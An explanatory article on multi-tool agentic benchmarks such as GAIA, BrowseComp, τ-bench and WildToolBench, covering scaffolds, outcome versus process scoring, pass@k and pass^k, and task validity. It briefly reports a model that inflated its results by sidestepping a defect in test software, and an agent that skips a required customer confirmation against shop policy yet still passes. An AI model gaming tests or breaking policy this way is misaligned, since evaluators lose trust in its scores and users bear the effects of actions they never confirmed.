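# Multi-tool agentic benchmarks: what they measure and how agents can pass without orchestrating tools

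## What is a multi-tool agentic benchmark, and how is it run?

A multi-tool agentic benchmark tests AI agents on tasks designed to require more than one tool. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it can call tools, read what they return and choose its next step. The benchmark consists of a set of tasks, the tools the agent may use (typically web search and a place to run code), and a grader, which is a program or a second model that marks each attempt. Two well-known examples are GAIA, whose questions combine web search with reasoning, and BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find on the open web but easy to check.

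Orchestration means planning across tools, which includes dividing a task, choosing and ordering tools, passing results from one to the next, and changing the plan when a result calls for it. People usually take a high score on a multi-tool benchmark as evidence that an agent can do this. But most graders check only what the agent delivers at the end, so how well a score supports that conclusion depends on how the benchmark is run and scored.

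### One run, from prompt to verdict

In an invented example, an agent must find the year from 2011 to 2019 in which a museum's visitor numbers grew by the largest percentage. The agent has a search tool, a tool that opens web pages, and a code interpreter.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes, step by step, the typical agent loop used by Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The software around the model first assembles a prompt from general instructions, the task, and a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and its permitted arguments. The model responds with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request that names one tool and fills in its arguments. The model cannot run anything itself, so the surrounding software carries out the call, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and queries the model again.

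For the museum, the first call might be a search for annual reports. The second call opens one of the results. That report stops at 2015, so the model searches again. Once it has all ten yearly figures, it writes a few lines of Python to calculate the nine growth rates, reads the output and replies "2014". A reply without a tool call ends the loop. The grader then compares "2014" with the answer key and marks the run as a pass or a fail.

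In *Toward Efficient Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the same cycle into memory, planning, tool use and observation, repeated until the agent reaches a solution. They say an agent differs from a plain language model because it acts over several steps, calls external tools, and bases later decisions on what it has retrieved or stored.

The model retains nothing between queries, so the prompt must contain everything it needs to know about the run so far. The prompt grows with every tool call, but the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls in a single turn and exhaust the window. Codex deals with this by replacing the history with a shorter version, which the model then works from. The evaluator can still keep the full record of reasoning, tool calls and results, called the trajectory.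 It is the main evidence of how the agent arrived at "2014".

### What each tool lets the model do

A search API takes a query and returns a list of matching pages or passages, often with a short extract from each. A page-opening tool such as Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* takes an address and returns the full text of the page or PDF. An agent usually searches, picks the promising results, opens them and analyses the text. Opening pages uses up context quickly. An average web page takes about 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a research paper about 125,000. Anthropic's tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for instance in the user's message or in earlier search results, so a model being tested cannot go straight to an address it remembers.

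A code interpreter lets the model write programs and run them in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual machine. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* uses Python. The model reads the output and, if the code fails, can revise and rerun it until it works. The model can also process files, draw charts, and crop or enlarge images.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for linking AI applications to outside systems, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An MCP server is a program that offers tools, data and ready-made prompts in a standard format (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It may connect the model to a calendar, a customer database or a ticketing system, and what the model can do with the server depends on that system. Bolin's sample tool list includes a weather forecast from an MCP server alongside the command line and web search, and all three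 appear to the model as entries in the same list. This makes it easy for a benchmark designer to offer an agent many tools.

### A score belongs to a model, a scaffold and a tool set

The scaffold, which many papers call the harness, is everything that turns a model into an agent. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, define it as the prompts, tools and control logic. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together, though leaderboards often print only the model's name.

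A model's score can depend heavily on the scaffold it runs in. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in each of four scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in a scaffold named OpenHands. In another scaffold, PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. With one scored run per task, Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be luck, but its nineteen-task deficit in PI is much harder to explain that way. The trajectories suggest that small technical choices in the scaffolds affect results. PI's command line has no default time limit, and 34 runs across two benchmarks hung on a final command that never returned. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical failures. This rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 kept sending the same incomplete edit.

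These were terminal tasks, but the same pattern appears in other domains. In web navigation, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in one scaffold and OpenAI's models in another. On business tasks, *OfficePrism* (2026) compared ten models in five scaffolds each. The median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 8.6 percentage points, and the largest was 15.4.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the scaffold often accounts for at least as much of the variation in scores as the model does. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), by contrast, reports a statistical analysis across many benchmarks in which the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of scaffold effects. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models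 of comparable strength. The Harbor analysis also estimates one average effect per scaffold, so a scaffold that raises one model's score and lowers another's can appear nearly neutral. The choice of model probably matters more overall, but the scaffold can determine which of two leading models ranks higher when their scores are a few points apart.

A better tool can raise a benchmark score without any change in the model, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the model plans better. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tests search agents with interchangeable search engines. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.12% when a stronger engine replaced BM25, a classic keyword-matching method. On the same benchmark, *CORE* (2026) added a second, finer ranking stage to a different agent's search tool, and accuracy rose from 62.61% to 70.84%.

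### Scoring the result or scoring the route

Outcome scoring grades only the end result of a run. In one of its two main forms, the agent returns a short answer and the grader compares it to an answer key. The grader may require an exact match, check only that the key appears somewhere in the reply, or use a language model to judge whether the two mean the same thing.

In the second form, the agent changes something, and the grader compares the final state of a database or a set of files with a reference. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service test of this form. A language model plays the customer, and the agent talks to it while reading and writing a shop's database. In one task, the customer ends up returning a water bottle. The agent passes only if the final database is identical to the annotated goal state and its messages contain two amounts of money that the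 customer wanted to know. Each check scores 0 or 1, and the reward is their product. The reward does not depend on the rest of the conversation or on which records the agent looked up.

By design, the score doesn't depend on the route an agent takes, since many routes can lead to a good result. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that full marks may be necessary for real success but not sufficient. For example, an agent that books the return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation breaks the shop's policy and still passes.

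Process scoring grades the trajectory. *T1-Bench* (2026) compares the agent's tool calls with a reference list and passes a conversation only if it includes every reference call, with the right parameters and the same outputs. This check could catch the missing confirmation if the reference included it, but it also fails agents that complete the task in another valid way. In the museum task, an agent that located all ten figures in a single spreadsheet would lose marks if the reference list included opening two annual reports. Anthropic lists this brittleness as a general weakness of graders written in code. A language model that reads the trajectory against a rubric is more flexible, but it costs more, its verdicts vary, and it needs calibration against human graders. Outcome scoring is cheaper and easier to defend, which helps explain why it is so common.

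### One run or many

An agent may pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, because models sample their output partly at random. Evaluators therefore repeat runs, and they summarise the repeats in two quite different ways. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of k runs. Pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues proposed for work where customers need consistency, is the share that it solves in all k. If an agent succeeds in c out of n runs on a task, the estimates for that task are

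pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks. At k = 1 the two are equal, and this plain success rate is what most leaderboards show.

*AgentWorld* (2026) gives an example of how much pass@k and pass^k can differ. An agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, and k is 8. There are 45 ways to pick eight of the ten runs. All of them include at least one success, so pass@8 is 100%, but only one consists entirely of successes, so pass^8 is 1/45, or about 2.2%.

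The 2.2% is a rough estimate because it comes from only ten runs of one task. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row about 17% of the time (0.8 to the eighth power). *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which runs each of 507 business tasks 20 times, computes pass^k the same way, raising the observed success rate to the power k. Pass^k figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

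Averages over many tasks can show whether an agent's reliability varies between tasks. On Yao and colleagues' retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, was about 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%. So the agent must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

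Pass^k is useful for judging whether an agent can plan because it removes luck. An agent that guessed blindly among the museum's nine possible years would be right at least once in eight runs 61% of the time, but would almost never be right in all eight. An agent can still pass by using a shortcut that works every time, such as an answer the model has memorised.

### From a score to an ability

A passing grade shows that an agent can plan across tools only if the grade is correct and the task requires that ability. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), an audit of widely used tests, calls these two conditions outcome validity and task validity. A test has outcome validity if the grader's verdict correctly shows whether the agent did the task. It has task validity if an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability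 the test is meant to measure.

The museum question could lack either task validity or outcome validity. If a press release announces that 2014 brought the fastest growth in the museum's history, an agent can find the answer with one search, without gathering figures or computing anything. The grader is right to accept that answer, but the question lacks task validity because it no longer requires several tools. If the grader accepts any reply that contains "2014", an agent can pass by listing all nine years. The test then lacks outcome validity, even if the question is well chosen.

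A task is valid only relative to the ability it is stated to measure. With the press release online, the museum question is still a fair test of whether an agent can find the answer, but it no longer tests orchestration. Readers can't tell from the score which of these abilities the task tested.

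## What does orchestration require beyond calling tools correctly?

Orchestration is the skill of making several tool calls work together. To judge whether a task tests it, one first has to separate it from invocation, the simpler skill of making a single call correctly by picking the right function for a request and filling in its arguments in a form the tool accepts.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* that researchers use terms such as "tool calling" and "orchestration" loosely, although they refer to different levels of ability. Early work mostly tested whether a model could select one tool and call it properly. The survey treats orchestration as a separate problem because the decisions an agent makes within one task affect each other.

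### A question that takes four calls

Suppose an agent with a search tool, a page-opening tool and a code interpreter gets this question:

> In the race that produced the current men's marathon world record, by what percentage was the women's winning time longer than the men's?

The agent first searches for the men's marathon world record and learns that Sabastian Sawe ran 1:59:30 at the London Marathon on April 26, 2026. It then searches for the results of that race, opens one of the pages it finds, and reads that Tigst Assefa won the women's race in 2:15:41. Finally, it runs a few lines of Python to convert the times to 7,170 and 8,141 seconds and divide the difference, 971, by the men's time, which gives an answer of 13.5%.

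A dependency graph represents each call as a point, with an arrow from one call to another if the second needs something the first returns. The graph for this task has four points and four arrows. An arrow runs from the first search to the second, because the agent can't look up the results until it knows which race to look for. Another runs from the second search to the page, because the search supplies the page's address. Two arrows lead to the calculation, one from the page, which gives the women's time, and one from the first search, which gives the men's. These dependencies allow the calls to be made in only one order.

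A second agent reads the same question, notices that it involves a men's record and a women's time, and sends two searches at once, for the men's and women's marathon world records. Both queries are well formed and return accurate results. The women's record is 2:09:56, which Ruth Chepng'etich ran in Chicago in 2024. The agent opens a page to confirm this, runs correct code on the two times, and answers 8.7%.

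Every tool call succeeded and every fact was true, but the agent treated the second search as independent of the first, so it took the women's time from a different race. As a result, it correctly gave the gap between the two world records instead of answering the original question.

### The parts of orchestration

Answering the marathon question requires all the main parts of orchestration. The agent has to divide the task, which here means noticing that the answer depends on the name of the race, which the question doesn't give. It has to choose tools, since a search extract may be enough for the record but the women's time probably requires opening a page. It has to order the calls by their dependencies. It also has to pass results between calls, by putting "London 2026" into the second query and keeping 1:59:30 available for the calculation two calls later.

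An agent also has to change its plan when a result is surprising. A model trained before April 2026 will have learned an older men's record from a different race, and it has to discard that record when the first search contradicts it. The second search might return results from an earlier London Marathon, and the agent would then have to notice the date and search again. Finally, the agent has to stop once it has computed the answer, 13.5%. If it stops after the first search, it has no answer, and if it keeps searching after computing one, it wastes time and money.

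None of this requires the agent to write out a plan beforehand. Xu and colleagues define orchestration as a series of choices. At each step the agent takes an action

a ∈ (D × U) ∪ {Finish(y)}

where D is the set of tools, U is the set of valid arguments, and Finish(y) ends the run with the answer y. Each choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. Invocation concerns whether one pair of tool and arguments is right for a given request. Orchestration concerns how each choice follows from the earlier ones. An agent that works out its next step only after reading the last result can orchestrate perfectly well, provided it notices what the remaining steps need.

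### Testing single calls

Function-calling benchmarks test little besides invocation. The best known is *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). In its basic form, a model receives a request and descriptions of one or more functions, and has to write the matching call. The grader parses the call into a syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments, and compares this with a reference. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), formatting and argument order can differ from the reference, but the types must be right. The text "26" would fail where a function expects the number 26. Some BFCL tasks offer several functions to choose from, some need several calls at once, and some offer no suitable function, so the model should make no call.

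The agent that answered 8.7% could pass a test like this on all four of its calls if a user had asked for each one separately. Patil and colleagues found that leading models excelled at single-turn calls, but that memory, decisions that depend on changing circumstances, and multi-step reasoning remained open problems. They and their collaborators have since widened the benchmark. According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, version 4 covers web search, reading and writing memory, and format sensitivity as building blocks for agents.

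The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) calls single-call tests the diagnostic foundation for evaluating tool use. That seems right, since an agent that can't form a valid call can't carry out any plan. But *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) concluded from 27 papers that agents that can do the parts of a task don't reliably complete the whole task. One of its examples is TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark in which agents plan multi-day trips under many constraints. GPT-4 produced a fully valid itinerary in only 0.6% of cases, although it met individual constraints far more often. Stronger reasoning models later reached about 10%, and about 65% with outside programs that check the plans.

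Part of that gap arises because errors compound. An agent that meets each of ten independent constraints 90% of the time will meet all ten only 35% of the time, even if combining them adds no difficulty. Similarly, a task with five tool calls gives an agent five chances to mistype an argument. A low score on long tasks is therefore weak evidence of poor planning, unless the benchmark can distinguish bad plans from accumulated small errors.

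### Testing whole plans

One way to separate orchestration from correct tool calling is to grade each part of a plan separately. *DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models descriptions of 26 disaster-response tools, many of them easy to confuse, and 233 tasks that take between one and nine steps. The models write plans without running any tools. The grader checks the tools, the parameters and the dependencies between steps, and a plan passes only if everything matches the reference plan.

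Choosing the right tools can be a small part of orchestration. A simple program without a language model picked the right tools in 51.07% of the tasks but got no complete plan right. The best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 73.39% of complete plans right with its best planning method, and the models' accuracy fell sharply on plans longer than two steps.

Chen and colleagues also located the first error in each failed plan. Most often it was the wrong tool or a wrongly filled parameter. A wrong parameter can be a failure of invocation, if the input is badly formed, or of orchestration, if it refers to the wrong earlier result. The two skills are therefore harder to separate in real failures than in the definitions.

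*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) presents WildToolBench, a benchmark that allows for more than one good plan. It contains 256 dialogues of four tasks each, based on patterns in real user logs. Yu and colleagues object that BFCL's third version, which introduced dialogues, uses unrelated tasks that usually state everything the model needs. In WildToolBench, later tasks rely on things said earlier. About a quarter of the tasks need several tool calls.

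For these tasks, human annotators mark which calls depend on which, and a program lists every valid path, meaning every order of calls that respects the dependencies. The grader then compares the agent's calls with these paths one by one. The marathon question would have one valid path. A question that needed only the two world records and a calculation would have three, because either search could come first or both could run together. The grader records whether the agent finishes, how far it gets before it leaves every valid path, and whether it takes the shortest one.

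Yu and colleagues tested 57 models and grouped the tasks by the pattern of calls they need. In a sequential task, calls depend on earlier results. In a parallel task, the calls are independent, and a mixed task has both kinds of calls. The table shows the percentage of each type that four of the stronger models solved, with single-call tasks for comparison.

| Model | Single call | Parallel | Sequential | Mixed |
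|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.16 | 54.78 | 31.25 | 25.00 |
| GLM-4.5 | 57.81 | 51.59 | 31.25 | 21.43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 56.64 | 54.14 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| GPT-5 | 46.09 | 43.31 | 37.50 | 16.67 |

These models date from 2025 and are weaker than today's, so the differences between columns are more informative than the absolute scores. Claude scored only about five points lower when it had to make several independent calls instead of one, but 35 points lower on mixed tasks. Parallel tasks also give an agent several chances to make a mistake, so individual mistakes can't explain most of the larger drop unless the mixed tasks are also much longer. Dependencies between calls are the likelier cause. The sequential column covers too few tasks to add much. Its scores are all multiples of 6.25%, which implies about 16 tasks, so GPT-5's lead over Claude there is a single task.

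The benchmark's main result, that no model completed more than 15% of whole dialogues, is weak evidence about orchestration. Gemini 2.0 Thinking did best, at 14.45%. It solved 61% of individual tasks, and an agent with that success rate would solve four independent tasks in a row about 14% of the time. Most of the tasks in those dialogues also don't involve several tools.

GPT-5's low scores also need careful interpretation. It solved fewer single-call tasks than the older GPT-4o, which solved 60.16%, and redundant calls made up 31.67% of GPT-5's errors. Some of those calls may have been harmless double checks that were marked as failures because the grader accepts only a fixed list of paths.

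### Testing plans without running them

In tests that run real tools, a good plan can fail because a website is down or the model misreads a page. *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, July 2026) avoids this by simulating the execution. The model under test plans work for a team of agents. It receives a list of subtasks with their dependency graph, a limit on how much text each agent can hold, and a maximum number of agents. It then assigns each subtask to an agent. Whenever one agent needs another's result, the model must also specify in the plan that the result will be sent and how much of it to keep.

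A simulator then applies fixed rules to the plan. A subtask starts once its inputs are ready and its agent is free. If the plan leaves out a necessary transfer, the simulator halves the quality of that input. If an agent holds too much text, the simulator compresses it and some quality is lost. The score is

Score = (Q + E_time + E_token) / 3

where Q is the average quality of the final results, E_time measures how close the plan comes to the shortest possible running time, and E_token compares its use of tokens with that of a single agent. Because no agent actually does the work, the method used only 1.3% of the tokens and 10.3% of the time that real runs took.

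A simulated score is useful only if it predicts real performance. Ren and colleagues compared six models' scores with the quality of their work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found a high correlation of 0.816 (p = 0.047). With only six models, however, removing one can change the correlation substantially. It falls to 0.421 without Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini and rises to 0.949 without GLM-5.1. The simulated time and token figures make up two thirds of the score, but they did not reliably predict the real ones.

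A separate experiment by Ren and colleagues is more persuasive. For 20 real tasks, they used the simulator to look for a missing handoff between agents and added it to the plan. The average grade for the real work rose from 3.754 to 4.150 out of 5. But they compared the revised plans only with unchanged ones, so the gain might partly come from sharing more information of any kind.

The main finding is that models more often fail to pass results between subtasks as plans grow. With 10 subtasks, no model left out more than 0.43 of these transfers per plan on average. With 100, the averages ranged from 0.07 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 22.70 for Doubao. When Ren and colleagues removed the penalty for missing transfers, Gemini's lead over Doubao in quality shrank from 0.247 to 0.011. Among these planners, then, the quality score mostly measures how reliably they include the transfers. How much that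 matters in real work depends on whether halving the quality is a realistic penalty for leaving them out.

OrchBench also doesn't test whether a planner can work out the subtasks and their dependencies, as the marathon question requires, because it supplies both. A planner would already know that the second search depends on the first, so it couldn't make the mistake that led to 8.7%. The planners in OrchBench and DisasterBench also never see a tool result that could lead them to revise their plans, and WildToolBench ends an attempt after a call outside every valid path, even if the agent could have recovered.

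Other studies disagree about which part of orchestration causes the most trouble. *RecToolBench* (2026), which tests models on recommendation tasks, found faulty reasoning about dependencies in 54.1% of GPT-5.4's failures on level-four tasks and failure to retrieve the right item in 53.6%, with some overlap. But *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (2026) reports that models made fewer errors with values from earlier calls than with values they had to extract from the user's request. Their most common failure was to make a parameter error and then stop too early. This failure starts with an invocation error, but a better orchestrator would have corrected the parameter and continued.

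### Does the method matter if the answer is right?

These tests assume that it matters how an agent reaches its answer, and many people who build agents would disagree. A user who asks the marathon question wants 13.5%, and has no reason to mind if the agent skips some of the four calls because it finds both winners' times on one page. A single program can also replace several tool calls.

Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide to evaluating coding agents, warns that a model may take an unexpected but correct path through a complex task. In such cases, it advises developers to check outcomes rather than enforce a rigid sequence of tools. Anthropic similarly notes that the autonomy and flexibility that make agents useful also make them harder to evaluate.

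The more capable the agents, the stronger this argument becomes, because a designer's reference plan is more likely to be worse than what the agent finds. *Agent Evals Are Living System Tests* describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, although the user got a better outcome. Even the formal definition by Xu and colleagues fits this view. The agent's aim in it is to maximise the expected value of

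R(q, τ, y) − λ · Cost(τ)

where R is the reward for doing task q with trajectory τ and answer y, and λ sets how much cost counts. Nothing in the formula requires a particular method. If two routes earn the same reward, the cheaper one is better orchestration.

An agent's method matters because people use benchmarks to predict how it will do on untested questions. A score can predict that only if the method that earned it also works on those questions. A model that has memorised "13.5%" as the answer to the marathon question passes today but fails as soon as someone breaks the record. An agent that looked everything up gets the same score, but its score is better evidence that it can answer new questions.

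Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an apparent improvement in a model's results that an Anthropic engineer named Buleandra examined. The model had sidestepped a defect in the test software, and much of the improvement disappeared once Buleandra repaired the defect. A developer who looked only at results would have expected the gain to carry over to other work.

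Evidence from trajectories is harder to interpret. *VTC-Bench* (2026), which tests models on chains of image-processing tools, found that even models with high pass rates departed from the reference sequences and relied on trial and error. An agent might depart from a reference because it has found a better sequence, but the models also made many redundant calls, which suggests that they were often searching blindly. That can work well when a wrong call does no harm, as with cropping an image, but it would be a poor way to handle payments, where a call may be impossible to undo.

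The disagreement is largely about how closely future tasks will resemble the tested ones. A company that tests an agent on a sample of its own customers' requests, with the tools and data the agent will have in deployment, can reasonably judge it by results alone, because a shortcut that works in the test will probably work in practice. Someone who claims that a model can plan across tools in general needs evidence beyond results, because the shortcut may not exist elsewhere.

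The benchmark still doesn't have to prescribe a sequence of calls. If designers write questions that can't be answered from memory or from a single page, a correct answer is good evidence of orchestration, whichever calls the agent made.

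## How are the tasks built, and what do their designers assume?

The best-known attempt to write such questions is *GAIA*, whose approach many later benchmark designers imitate or dispute. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) wanted questions that are simple for people in principle but take a series of accurate steps, so that an AI system could get the answer only by carrying out those steps. They collected 466 questions, each with one short factual answer such as a name or a number. Some come with an image, a spreadsheet or another file.

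One of the easier questions is how many patients enrolled in a clinical trial on acne and the bacterium H. pylori, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. One of the hardest begins with a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent has to identify the one who looks smaller, find which astronaut group that person belonged to, and work out which member of the group spent the least time in space and how many minutes they spent there.

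### How people wrote and checked GAIA's questions

The researchers wrote the first questions and gave them to paid annotators as examples, along with a list of rules. Each answer had to rest on a reliable source, such as Wikipedia, and could not change over time or already exist in plain text on the internet. For harder questions, the researchers suggested combining several sources. Annotators also answered their own questions and recorded the steps, tools and time each one required.

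Two other annotators then answered every new question independently. A question passed if both agreed with its author, or if one agreed and the other had made a clear mistake. Of 623 questions, 68% passed as written, ranging from 75% of the easiest to 47% of the hardest. The team repaired or dropped the rest. Each question took about two hours of annotators' time on average.

The checks tested only whether a question had a single right answer, and nobody had to show that solving it required the tools the question writer had used.

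The annotators' notes also determine a question's official difficulty. Level 1 questions generally need at most one tool and five steps. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools, and Level 3 questions can take any number of steps and tools. Mialon and colleagues note that a step has no single definition and that many paths may lead to an answer, so they used the annotators' counts as a proxy. They applied the limits loosely. The acne question is in Level 1 even though its annotator's solution has eight steps, several of them single clicks.

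Level 1 has 146 of the 466 questions, so by the designers' account, nearly a third of this multi-tool benchmark generally needs one tool at most.

### The first scores

Mialon and colleagues tested people, a search engine and several versions of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The table gives the percentage of questions each got right. The overall figures in the last four rows are calculated from the level scores and the number of questions.

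| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 146 | 245 | 75 | 466 |
| Human annotators | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 92 |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no tools | 13.0 | 5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| AutoGPT | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4, no tools | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 | 4 |
| Web search | 7.4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

GAIA is famous for the gap between its human score of 92% and a model score of 15%, but both figures need some qualification. The human score comes from the annotators who validated the questions, and it counts only questions that passed validation. To pass, a question had to be answered correctly by at least one of its two annotators, so the human score could not have fallen below 50%.

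The 15% score overstates the model's ability in another way, because people did part of the orchestration. For each question, testers guessed which plugins (add-on tools for ChatGPT) the model would need and selected them by hand. AutoGPT, a program that let GPT-4 choose its own tools, did much worse, and on Level 2 it scored lower than GPT-4 with no tools.

For the web search row, a person typed each question into a search engine and checked whether the first page of results revealed the answer. It did for 7.4% of Level 1 questions and for none at the other levels.

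GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the model, got about half as many questions right without tools as GPT-4 did with them. Some of the questions it got right may be puzzles, which need no tools. But annotators generally needed a combination of tools for Level 2, and GPT-4 Turbo got 5.5% of those questions right without any.

### A benchmark that was meant to resist gaming

Mialon and colleagues list "non-gameability" among GAIA's aims. They argue that a system must plan and complete several steps because the final answer does not appear in plain text in models' training data. They also argue that the questions are too varied to solve by brute force, that the answers are too exact to get right by luck, and that anyone who suspects cheating can read the model's reasoning. They conclude that a gain in accuracy reflects real progress.

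Mialon and colleagues concede that most GAIA questions "can be solved equally well via different combinations of capabilities", for instance because one model has memorised evidence that another would have to search for. GPT-4 without tools solved some questions for which annotators had browsed the web, mostly because it had memorised the facts it needed to combine. Models without tools also solved a few questions that came with files or images, using methods the annotators hadn't used. GAIA doesn't grade the trajectory, because its designers saw no simple way to grade different paths to the same answer.

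The argument shows only that a model has to combine the facts correctly itself. It may already remember those facts, even if the answer isn't on any web page. For example, a model that remembers both winners' times from the London Marathon can work out the 13.5% without searching, even if nobody has ever published that figure. Anyone who read its reasoning would see this, but the score would be the same.

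The last step of at least one GAIA question was also unprotected, because the answer appeared in plain text on the internet, which the benchmark's rules forbade. The question asks in which city certain Vietnamese moth specimens, described in a 2010 paper, ended up. GPT-4 with a browser ran one search and found the paper, whose title states that the specimens are in St. Petersburg. Mialon and colleagues present this run as an example of how effective a proper web search can be.

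"GAIA: A Benchmark for General AI Assistants" predicts that the benchmark will become less useful as its questions leak into training data or its sources disappear from the web. It calls static benchmarks "broken benchmarks in the making" and suggests replacing broken questions every year.

### The smaller GAIA that many papers report

Mialon and colleagues published the answers to 166 questions and held back the other 300 for a leaderboard. Researchers scoring their own systems therefore tend to use the questions with published answers. *Agent KB* (2025) counts 165 of these, with 53 in Level 1, 86 in Level 2 and 26 in Level 3. An agent that failed every Level 3 question could still score 84%.

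Many papers, including *ReThinker* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), cut this down further to 103 text-only questions, leaving out the images, audio and spreadsheets that call for tools other than search.

Tang and colleagues report that the model Kimi K2, with tools, scored 57.7% on the text-only questions. They graded answers with a language model, whereas the original test requires a nearly exact match, so their figure can't be compared with the 2023 figures of 15% and 92% to measure progress.

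### BrowseComp and the question written backwards

GAIA's question writers mostly started from a source and asked something about it. BrowseComp (2025) reverses the order. The writer picks an answer, gathers facts about it, and writes a question that describes the answer only through those facts. Each fact fits many candidates, so the answer is hard to find even for a person with a browser and two hours, but anyone who has the right candidate can confirm it quickly.

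*K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) calls this information asymmetry and bases a Korean test on it. One question asks for the title of a song that is the fourth track on a 2025 album, has a five-character Korean title, and includes the word for "it's okay" seven times in its lyrics. The answer is "Convenience Store Girl".

Questions of this form reward guessing. Suppose 1,000 songs fit the first clue and checking each one takes one page. An agent that checks them in random order will open about 500 pages on average. A model that remembers the song only well enough to place it among its five best guesses needs at most five pages. Both agents run searches, open pages and finish with evidence for their answer, so their searches can look equally thorough, although one is shorter.

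Guessing the answer to the marathon question saves the agent no work, because the only way to check 13.5% is to find both times and do the division, which is the whole task. Mialon and colleagues also describe GAIA's questions as hard to solve and easy to verify, but they mean easy for a grader who has the answer key. In BrowseComp, the agent can verify a guess itself by checking it against the clues in the question.

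Some backwards questions are harder to exploit. About half of the 300 questions that Korean speakers wrote for K-BrowseComp are chains, in which each finding leads to the next search. One starts from a question in a 2018 mock exam, which leads to a poet, then to the poet's tenth collection, then to its thirteenth poem. A model that guesses the poem still has to connect it to the exam. The other half, including the song question, give several independent clues that the answer must satisfy, so the searches don't depend on one another. These questions test persistence and bookkeeping more than the ability to order calls. The rules for writing both kinds of question don't require any tools beyond searching and reading.

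A question written backwards can still have an answer that is easy to find. Lee and colleagues also had Claude Code draft 268 questions this way from web pages, then used a series of filters to reject 168, most of them because an ordinary search turned up the answer. The remaining 100 had to be questions that two smaller models failed to answer correctly, which is one reason the best score on them was only 26%.

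Lee and colleagues cite scores of 84.4% for GPT-5.5 and 83.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the original BrowseComp. On their own human-written questions, the two models scored 45.67% and 30%. They found no single cause for the lower scores. Some models stopped searching too early or failed to produce stable tool calls, while others found relevant Korean pages but then lost track of candidates or clues. Lee and colleagues also limited every agent to ten searches per question, which hurts most on questions that need many searches.

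### Benchmarks built on tool servers

GAIA lets agents use any tools. Some other benchmarks provide a fixed set of tools, usually through MCP servers, with tasks designed around those tools.

To build the tasks in *MCP-Bench*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) started from the tools. They had a language model look for chains in which one tool's output fits the next tool's input, write a task around each chain, and then rewrite the task in vague everyday language that names no tools. People inspected the results. In one task, the agent has to plan a week of hiking and camping around Denver, with driving times, weather forecasts and park alerts.

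Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) relied on human experts to build the tasks in *MCP-Atlas*. In each task, the agent sees between 6 and 37 tools and needs 2 to 8 of them for the solution. The rest are distractors, similar enough to the needed tools to look useful.

The tasks in Toolathlon resemble office work. In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set up real software with realistic contents, such as a mailbox full of messages or a course with dozens of students. In one task, the agent collects students' homework from e-mail attachments, runs their Python programs, and enters a grade for each student in the course software. Building a task took four to six hours, and each round of checking took about five more.

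*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone and its owner's messages, contacts and calendar. The simulated world keeps changing while the agent works. For example, a friend might reply to suggest another meeting time, and the agent then has to update the calendar.

*MCPMark* (2025) covers only five applications. Li and colleagues complain that its prompts spell out detailed steps, which leaves the agent less to plan.

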